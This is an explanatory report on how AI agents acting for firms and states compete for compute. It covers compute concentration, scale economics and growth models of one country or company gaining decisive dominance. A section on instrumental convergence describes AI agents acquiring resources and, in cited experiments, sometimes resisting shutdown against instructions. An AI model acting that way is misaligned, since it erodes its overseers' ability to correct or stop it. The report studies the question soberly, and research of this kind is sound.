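# Competition for resources between AI agents acting for firms and states, and whether computing power gives lasting advantage

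## AI agents, the parties they act for, and the compute they need

Firms and states are beginning to compete through AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. Compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips, partly determines how good an agent is and how many copies of it a principal can run at once. A handful of companies in a few countries own most of those chips. Economists, security scholars and AI researchers disagree about whether this gives the owners a lasting advantage or only a temporary one.

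Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to choose products, buy stock, set prices and bargain without asking at each step. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from the economics of contracts, where the standard problem is that no employer can write down in advance what an employee should do in every case. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI developers face the same problem when they specify the reward that trains a system. An agent may therefore pursue something slightly different from what its principal meant.

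### Two firms with one supplier

Alder and Birch are hypothetical firms that assemble electric bicycles. They buy battery cells from the same supplier, which cannot fill both firms' orders, and they sell to the same shops. Each firm has an AI agent that negotiates for cells, prices the bicycles, answers customers and tests motor designs in simulation.

Each agent runs on a model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers by exposing the network to data and rewarding good results. Inference means running the finished model, which uses compute every time the agent reads an email or works out a counter-offer. Both firms rent their chips from the same cloud company, so they compete for chips as well as for cells and customers.

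Extra compute can help Alder in four ways. First, it can help produce a better model. Large training runs need many chips, and so do the experiments that lead to further progress, according to the *Epoch impact report 2025* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A bicycle maker would more likely train an existing model a little further on its own sales and engineering records than train a frontier model from scratch.

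More compute also lets a firm run more copies of a model, each starting with the full skill of the original. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Hadfield and Koh write that when a firm improves one agent, it can copy the improvement to all the others, which no employer can do with staff.

A firm can instead use the same chips for speed, giving each copy more hardware so that it answers sooner. This matters if the supplier gives its last batch of cells to whoever replies first. Or the firm can let each copy reason for longer before it makes an offer, with more intermediate steps and more of the correspondence in memory.

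### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

In a hypothetical example, Alder has 1,000 chips for a month. One copy of its agent needs one chip and finishes a task, such as a negotiation, in two hours. Doubling a copy's speed takes four chips. Quadrupling the reasoning it does on each task makes the task last eight hours. If Alder uses 400 chips for a month of training, the improved model will do each task with a third less compute.

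| How Alder uses its 1,000 chips | Tasks finished per day |
|---|---|
| Ordinary copies only | 12,000 |
| 250 copies at double speed | 6,000, each in one hour |
| 1,000 copies with four times the reasoning | 3,000 |
| 400 chips on training, 600 on ordinary copies | 7,200 this month, 18,000 from next month |

The best row depends on the job. Alder wants ordinary copies for thousands of customer queries, but for the one contract that settles its supply of cells, it would give up many tasks to get a better offer. A mixed division will usually beat all four rows. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from the site of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, gives a rule for finding it called the resource balance principle, which says that each use should contribute equally at the margin. If V is the value of everything the agents achieve, and x₁ to x₄ are the chips given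 to training, copies, speed and reasoning, then Alder maximises V subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1,000. At the best division, ∂V/∂xᵢ has the same value λ for every use that receives any chips. If one more chip added more value in reasoning than in copies, Alder would move a chip from copies to reasoning. λ is also the most that Alder should pay to rent one more chip.

Training fits this rule badly because half a training run may be worth nothing. It also favours firms with more chips. During its month of training, Alder completes 4,800 fewer tasks a day, or 144,000 in all, and the better model makes up the loss in 24 days. Suppose Birch has 10,000 chips and does the same training. It gives up the same 144,000 tasks, but the improvement applies to ten times as many chips, so Birch makes up the loss in under three days. This assumes that both firms have to do the training themselves. If Alder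 could buy or copy the improved model, Birch would lose most of its advantage from size.

A count of chips is also only a rough guide to how much work agents can do. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The difference reflects gains in things like memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. So a firm and its rivals could each run far more work of last year's quality without adding chips.

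### Why almost any goal calls for resources

More chips would probably help Alder's agent do whatever Alder asks of it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an early version of the general argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and surviving, are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line about survival, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and summarises a proof by Turner and colleagues. They showed that, in a wide class of environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to move toward states of high power, which are roughly those that keep many outcomes within reach.

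Arbel and colleagues make the argument more strongly for compute, which they call a "hard resource constraint". Their examples are a swarm of agents that runs a vending machine and another that manages a factory's inventory. Both need stock, money and permissions, but an agent with no compute cannot run at all. Compute is as necessary to an agent as food is to a person, but a person who eats twice as much does not think twice as well. An agent with twice the compute can become two agents, or one that reasons for twice as long.

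Arbel and colleagues argue that anyone who controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does, so courts should confiscate the assets of AI-run legal entities that break the law. A cloud company that can end a rental of computing power, or a state that can block a shipment of chips, has similar leverage over other people's agents.

None of this shows how much an agent will try to acquire. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and compute as resources useful for any end, but concedes that "any end" involves quite a bit of idealisation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further, arguing that a reason to expect agents to pursue some resources does not establish that they will go to extremes to get them. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few rob banks to get it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity.

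Experiments on present systems have produced mixed results. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), researchers placed agents in simulated workplaces with files, tools, written policies and logs, and recorded whether they gathered resources or resisted shutdown against instructions. With 168 samples per model, agents sometimes did so, but relatively rarely and not necessarily as part of a strategy against people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cautions that when a test scores a model's written answers, a worrying answer does not establish that the model has a matching internal goal.

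For competition between firms and states, though, the modest claim is nearly enough. Alder already wants to win, so its agent can work out that more chips would help without having any drive of its own, and Alder will probably approve the purchase. Rivalry also raises the number of chips worth buying. A bicycle maker with no competitor would stop renting chips when the next one cost more than it earned, but once Birch is bidding for the same cells, the value of Alder's next chip depends on how many Birch has.

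### Other scarce resources

Compute needs electricity before anything else. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips together need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Power stations and data centres also need land, permits and local acceptance. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening limits on building in the United States.

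Money helps AI developers win customers, who in turn bring in more money. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Fast-growing revenue from customers helped make this possible. Customers also bring data. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents' work produces training data that then improves the agents.

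Chips that train or run a large model have to exchange data constantly, and slow connections between them leave expensive hardware idle. Yet national AI strategies tend to overlook networking hardware, among other things, according to *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026).

### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of simple arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

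Most of the chips went to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

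The split by country is about as uneven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) notes that this leaves 18% for all other countries, over a period that runs to June 2026.

The two figures for China measure different things. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies own, wherever they are, and excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, perhaps a third of China's total. The 10% figure is based on chips' destination. In an older count of large chip clusters by location, from May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about three-quarters. All three counts put the United States far ahead,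 but China's exact share depends on which count is used.

A country's share also does not show what its government can command, because neither a firm's headquarters nor its activity in the country gives the government control by itself. Liu and Turobov distinguish between these two ties. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

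Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new computing capacity doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the chips added in any nine months roughly equal all the chips added before them. Current owners' shares of the total would therefore shrink quickly if they stopped buying, and access to a large share of new chips may be worth more than a large stock of old ones.

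### Owning and renting

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop two of the leading families of models, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than a million.

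The hyperscalers rent some of their chips to outside customers, use some to train and run their own models, and use others to choose which advertisements and videos to show. The five frontier developers with the most compute, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's compute.

Renting compute lets a firm like Alder compete without building a data centre, and firms can even rent from their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. But a renter depends on the owner agreeing to renew and on the market price, which rose by about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened. Those who can't afford to buy or rent chips have fewer and worse agents acting for them, a gap some researchers call agentic inequality.

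The literature contains four competing views of where this competition leads. The first is that an early lead grows into dominance, because agents that do AI research help their owner build better agents. The second is that no such runaway will occur, but the largest companies will entrench themselves through their scale and their control of chips and cloud services. The third, contrary to both, is that leads erode as rivals copy methods, buy access and run cheaper models that are nearly as good. The fourth is that the contest itself causes harm through haste, waste and conflict, whoever comes out ahead.

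## The view that an early lead grows into dominance

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The first of the four views holds that AI could end this pattern. Once AI and robots can do nearly all the work that people do, growth may become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. An economy that is ahead when this begins would increase its relative lead every year.

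In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson applies the argument to countries and describes the conclusions as "lightly held". Davidson asks whether growth alone could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country that came to produce 99% of the world's output might gain such an advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

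A larger economy does not necessarily let a country dominate others, though. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, and nuclear weapons still stop the United States from dictating to either. Supporters of the view answer that a country with nearly all of the world's industry would eventually find a technical way around those weapons. Davidson's essay sets military responses aside and concentrates on the economics.

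### From output to labour and back

In the example of the two bicycle makers, Alder could spend its revenue on more chips, but it still needed people to assemble bicycles. Whole economies face the same limit. A country that keeps adding machines without adding workers soon has idle machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human-level AI and dextrous robots would remove this limit. A country could spend part of its output on chips, which run AI workers, and on robots, which do physical work. These would raise output, and part of the increase would buy more chips and robots.

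MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the number of robots could grow from the return on a single one. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year but works five times as many hours, it does $250,000 worth of work a year, less perhaps $25,000 for power, repairs and wear. It pays for itself in under six months, so owners who reinvested everything could double their robots about twice a year. That return would fall as robots became common and the price of their work dropped. Factories are slower to copy. If an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of factories are doing so at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that much faster doubling is physically possible.

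Reinvestment alone produces only steady exponential growth, because a factory that takes two years to copy itself today will take two years next time. The growth rate rises only if the expanding workforce also improves the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems that do research to make these improvements. Their model assumes that ideas get harder to find as technology advances and that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Even so, a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce a century of technological progress in that decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They concede that a shortage of laboratories and experiments would slow progress but doubt this would change the conclusion.

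Growth theorists have worked out when such a loop takes off. According to Trammell and Korinek, who review the theory, fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, but automating research alone might not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research: advances in each field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, output becomes infinite within six years.

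### How the lead widens

Davidson illustrates the divergence with a hyperbolic equation. Suppose that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y, because a larger economy supports more AI workers and more research. The growth rate is then kY, where k is a constant, and output rises by kY² a year:

dY/dt = kY²

Dividing by Y² and integrating from a starting output Y₀ gives 1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt, which rearranges to

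Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If a leader starts with an output of 60, a follower starts with 40, and k is 0.001, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 15% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 60% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 600% | 98% |

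If both had grown at 5% throughout, or at any other equal and constant rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%.

The follower does well by any ordinary standard. Its output nearly triples, and its growth rate rises to almost 12%. It reaches an output of 60 a little over eight years after the leader and stays about eight years behind from then on. But the leader grows far more in eight years late in the process than it did in eight years at the start.

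This result holds even if output never becomes infinite. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a gentler formula in which output at time t is e raised to the power t². A country one unit of time ahead of another on that path has an economy about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. The lead widens because growth keeps accelerating. If returns to scale diminished enough for growth to slow as economies got bigger, the same eight-year gap would matter less over time and the follower would close in.

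### Where the equation stops being believable

The formula breaks down at t = 1/(kY₀), when output becomes infinite. For the leader, this happens in year 16.7. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that in natural finite systems, frictions and limits usually slow such growth far earlier, producing an S-shaped curve.

The example becomes doubtful somewhat before year 16.7. In year 15 the leader's output is growing fast enough to double in about 14 months, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's robots and factories might allow. By year 16.5 the doubling time is six weeks. Davidson thinks that machines at the limits of technology could double in weeks, but he is guessing, because nobody has built such machines. The rise from 60% to 86% therefore requires the loop to work roughly as its proponents describe, and the rise from 86% to 98% requires it to keep working at speeds with no industrial precedent.

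A ceiling on growth would also make the lead temporary. If neither country can grow beyond an output of 6,000, the leader gets there in year 16.5 and stops, and the follower catches up about eight years later. Davidson accepts this. A country that had outgrown the world through better technology would have to turn its lead into something more durable before the others caught up.

### Trade, supply chains and precedent

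The equation also treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, entered a period of accelerating growth and traded with nobody, the other three-quarters of the world would outgrow it. It would also struggle to negotiate a larger share, because its share would shrink toward zero without a deal. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With that much, it can refuse to trade, and so can insist on terms that preserve its lead.

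Davidson thinks that the United States could cross the line by being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can automate both cognitive and physical work. Davidson bases this estimate on Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest, as Britain's roughly did, the ratio would be 8 to 3 and the American share about 70%. China's ratio is now 1 to 4, so the same relative growth would give it two-thirds of world output.

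Britain's rise is a weak basis for a forecast. It took four centuries, more than half of them before the industrial revolution, and at the end Britain still produced less than a tenth of the world's output. It shows that a technological leader can gain a lot of ground on the rest of the world, but gives little reason to think that a country with a quarter of the world economy could gain by the same factor.

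A bloc could pass the halfway mark without any such rise. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. Without Australia, which contributes about 1.5%, their share would fall below half.

Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and other production steps take place in several more countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60% of the smaller total. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to withdraw to get a better deal. If output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up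 what it had lost.

That reply works only if the losses are about equal. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others kept more than half of theirs, the leader would lose its majority. In a real break, the United States would lose Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, and the others would lose American AI. Which side suffered more would depend on how quickly American AI could reinvent what ASML and its suppliers know.

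One objection, which applies mainly to blocs, is that excluding outsiders sets a precedent for later excluding members. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy can leave the other 49 behind by trading only among themselves, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited into the first group should worry about being dropped from the second, and might prefer that nobody start. Davidson finds two answers especially compelling. A bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives its members a reason to exclude outsiders but not one another. And if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson also suggests that members might use AI to make binding promises never to split, or might take the risk, as people who stage coups do.

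The first answer is less reassuring for a bloc with barely half of world output, because any member could threaten to leave. The second assumes that the government keeps its power over the people and companies that own the AI, even though those owners might by then produce most of the output it taxes.

Davidson finds one further objection fairly convincing, that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

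### A small country or a single company

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the stronger claim that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it were months ahead when AI began rapidly improving itself, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example is Israel with a six-month lead. If AI made research and industry move 100 times faster, Israel would make fifty years of ordinary progress in those six months. Engineers elsewhere could take its products apart, but they would work at human speed, and whatever they learned would be out of date by the time they could use it.

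Davidson doubts that the followers would be so helpless. Their own AI would be only somewhat worse, and they might be able to rent the leader's. Once the burst of software progress ended, they could catch up in AI before most of the industrial growth happened. A company like ASML, whose machines the leader needs, might also hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up.

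Much of the disagreement is about how fast factories and robots can multiply. A country with 1% of the world's productive capacity needs between six and seven doublings to match the other 99%, even if the others do not grow. To do this in six months, it would have to double its capacity about every four weeks. At one doubling a year, it would need more than six years, far longer than a six-month lead in AI would last.

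The same arithmetic applies to a single company. In Davidson's version, a company gains a temporary monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research, and protects it by buying most of the world's compute. It then controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. But it also needs buildings, machines and vehicles, and the world's stock of these is worth about $400 trillion, roughly four times annual world output. The company could not buy them all, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

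Suppose the leader acquires $1 trillion of such machines and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If their value doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, enough to overtake the rest of the world. If it doubles every year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches less than $1.7 trillion. Even acquiring the first $1 trillion would be difficult, since by Davidson's account that is more than the United States government spends on physical capital in a year.

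Davidson later revised this part of the argument, saying the nine months should start after AI has finished its burst of self-improvement. AI would then be much better at designing machines, which makes fast doubling more plausible than the original estimate implied. A company also has an advantage over a country because it can coordinate its own actions and refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up, whereas a country's competing companies each profit from selling abroad. But governments would see a private company acquiring the means to build an army and would have strong reasons to step in. Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

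### Taking what nobody owns

A leader might make its advantage last by claiming resources before anyone else can use them. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest unclaimed resources are in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the expansion of Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The technological advantage did not last, but the modern state still draws power from the land.

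Expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent in two ways. First, countries might claim shares of the solar system equal to their shares of world output at a time when the leader is ahead. Second, the leader might claim most of it before the follower catches up. In the worked example, the leader reaches the ceiling of 6,000 about eight years before the follower. If it claimed 98% of the available sunlight in those years, the follower would eventually match its technology but have only about a fiftieth as much energy to run it on.

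A country with, say, 60% of output could take well over 60% of the resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that collecting solar energy in space would give first movers this kind of disproportionate share. Solar collectors would power asteroid mining, which would supply material for more collectors. After four years, the collecting area would be about 80 times its starting size, and a rival who noticed only then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Collectors closer to the Sun could also shade those behind them. These figures come from the author's unpublished modelling, and one commenter questioned whether anyone could hold permanent dominance, since power is hard to send over long distances in space and radiation damages equipment.

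Davidson leaves open whether moving first in space brings such a large advantage. Other countries could see what was coming and demand their share while they were still strong enough to get it. Commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guessed that there is so much room for growth on Earth that the contest might be over before space mattered. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on rules early, so that an attempt to seize everything would clearly break international law and others would be more likely to stop it in time. They think delay would do even more harm beyond the solar system, because distance may make other star systems easy to defend and their first settlers hard to remove.

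### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate in this way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist forecast American growth of 2.5% a year both around 2030 and around 2050. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. Even under this scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year, with a range from 1% to 7%.

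The conditional forecast is more informative because the rapid scenario already assumes most of the technological progress on which the superexponential argument depends. The economists reject the inference that capable machines would lead to explosive growth. Karger and colleagues found more generally that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

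Many of the economists' reasons concern delay. Electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and ageing populations and trade wars slow growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, adds that several economists saw no precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. However, the superexponential argument concerns economies that can manufacture their own workers, which past economies could not do.

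*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) offers a more direct challenge. It models production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks machines cannot yet do are "weak links" that hold back the rest. In a simple two-task case, output is 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task completed. If both are 10, output is 5. If AI then raises a without limit while people keep b at 10, output stays below 10.

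When Jones and Tonetti project past patterns of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In a second version, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will not come until AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links.

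So the weak-link model allows for explosive growth, but the date depends on the hardest tasks, many of them physical. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the framework but expects general-purpose robots to do such physical work by about 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then be constraints such as energy, and growth could exceed 30% a year by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by then.

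These differences decide how much a lead is worth. Davidson notes that a country 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead of it at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same path and the gap stays at 14 years, the leader's share of their combined output depends on how fast they end up growing:

| Growth rate that both reach | Where the rate comes from | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
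| 3% | Today's rate | 60% |
| 3.5% | Economists' median for the rapid scenario | 62% |
| 7% | Top of the economists' range for that scenario | 72% |
| 13% | Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario for 2040 | 85% |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor's lower figure for 2040 | 98% |
| 41% | Output doubling every two years | 99% |

The median economist expects output to grow by 3.5% a year even with very capable AI. At that rate, output doubles about every twenty years and the leader's share rises by about two percentage points. For the leader's share to reach 99%, output would have to double about every two years.

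## The view that scale and control of supply entrench the largest holders

The second of the four views holds that the biggest suppliers of AI have the lowest costs, and that a few companies and states control things everyone else has to buy. If so, the largest owners of compute could keep their position for decades, even if the economy grew no faster than it does today.

### Spreading the cost of a model

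Korinek and Vipra (2024) set out the economic case in *Concentrating Intelligence*. A provider pays a large part of the cost of a frontier model before it has any customers. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, costs the same whether the model later serves a thousand people or a hundred million. Epoch AI estimated that the computing for this stage cost $130 million for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a smaller fixed cost each time. After that the provider pays mainly for inference, which means running the model for users and is cheap by comparison.

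The average cost of a task is F/q + c, where F is the fixed cost of a model, q is the number of tasks it does in a year and c is the cost of running one task. In a hypothetical example, a large provider and an entrant each spend $1 billion a year on training and 10 cents to run each task, but the entrant runs a tenth as many tasks.

| | Large provider | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10 billion | 1 billion |
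| Training cost per task | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Running cost per task | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Average cost per task | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| Result at a price of $0.30 | $1 billion profit | $800 million loss |

Even if the entrant's engineers are just as good, it must spread its training costs over fewer customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training roughly tripled each year. Tripling training costs in the example would widen the gap in average cost from 90 cents to $2.70 if volumes stayed the same, but the gap would remain at 90 cents if volumes tripled too. Korinek and Vipra therefore expect the market to support fewer and fewer providers if costs rise faster than demand, but they could not tell which would rise faster.

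Demand has kept up so far for at least one developer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that Anthropic's stock-market filing listed compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but also a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. An entrant would need extremely patient investors to match those commitments.

Longer reasoning or cheaper training could shrink the large provider's advantage. If agents reasoned for so long that each task cost $1 to run, average costs would be $1.10 for the large provider and $2.00 for the entrant, so the entrant would be less than twice as expensive instead of more than five times. If instead the entrant could train a model nearly as good for $100 million, its average cost would be 20 cents, the same as the large provider's.

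A general-purpose model also brings economies of scope, meaning that several products cost less to make together than separately. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and negotiate the price of battery cells, and each new use helps pay for the original training. Scale also helps with hiring, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. Laboratories use access to compute to recruit them, and entrants often have to pay a premium to hire them away.

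### Learning from users

Hadfield and Koh point out that the data agents gather as they work can improve them. Better agents attract more customers and so gather more data. If this loop were strong enough, a small early lead could become impossible to overcome.

Korinek and Vipra think this feedback loop is real but weaker than in search engines or social networks, because user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch teaches a firm much less than the one before. Suppose an agent gains one point of quality each time its provider's stock of customer records grows tenfold, and that a leader has 100 million records and an entrant has 10 million. Another 10 million records would add 0.04 points for the leader and 0.30 for the entrant. But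 the leader, with ten times as many customers, will probably collect records ten times as fast. On these assumptions, both improve equally and the leader stays one point ahead.

Data that users created for other purposes may matter more. Google and Meta train their models on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and large platforms have restricted outsiders' access to their data. Other owners have also restricted access. In one survey that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A company that gathered its data before these restrictions has material that a newcomer may have to license. Simulated and machine-generated data can replace some of it, but producing such data takes compute.

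### Renting from a competitor

Google and Amazon are vertically integrated, meaning that they own successive stages of production. Google designs AI chips, rents them to other developers, holds a stake in Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models. Amazon designs chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and has invested in Anthropic since 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake, which cost about $8 billion, was worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Amazon therefore gains when customers choose Anthropic's models as well as when they choose its own.

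Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition authority, used their legal powers to obtain the contracts behind three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes investments that the developer must spend mostly on the investor's own cloud. Some terms make it harder for the developer to move to another cloud. The cloud companies also receive confidential information about their partners' models, finances and customers, which they could use to build competing products.

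A cloud company that owns chips might also try to undercut a rival developer that rents them. Suppose a task costs the company 6 cents to run, and it charges the rival 10 cents for the same computing. If the company sells its own agent's work at 9 cents a task, the rival cannot match that price without losing money. But when every chip is in demand, the company gives up 4 cents of profit on rent to earn 3 cents on each task its own agent does. Undercutting the rival then makes sense only if the company expects to recover the difference later, for example by raising prices once the rival has gone.

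Korinek and Vipra also acknowledge that integration has benefits. When a chip supplier and a model developer each add a profit margin, customers pay more than they would if one company did both and added a single margin. A combined firm can also build expensive, specialised equipment without fearing that its only customer will demand a lower price once it is built.

Events since 2024 do not show that investors can keep developers dependent on them. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to strangle OpenAI, but OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well. Large stakes do not necessarily bring votes, either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" hold mostly non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder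 matters. The FTC staff describe contract terms as of September 2024 and offer no formal legal or economic analysis. Their evidence shows that the cloud companies have some means of hurting rivals, but not whether any has used them.

Smaller developers have fared worse. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and link them to the rising cost of keeping up with the most advanced models.

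### How dependence becomes leverage

The political version of the argument dates back at least to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In it, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large state can gain political power by drawing smaller countries into trading mostly with it, then exploiting their dependence. Suppose a small country sells 40% of its exports to a large neighbour, and those exports make up 1% of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stopped, the small country would lose much of its income and the neighbour would be barely affected. The neighbour may never have to stop the trade, because the small country's government knows what would happen and avoids offending it.

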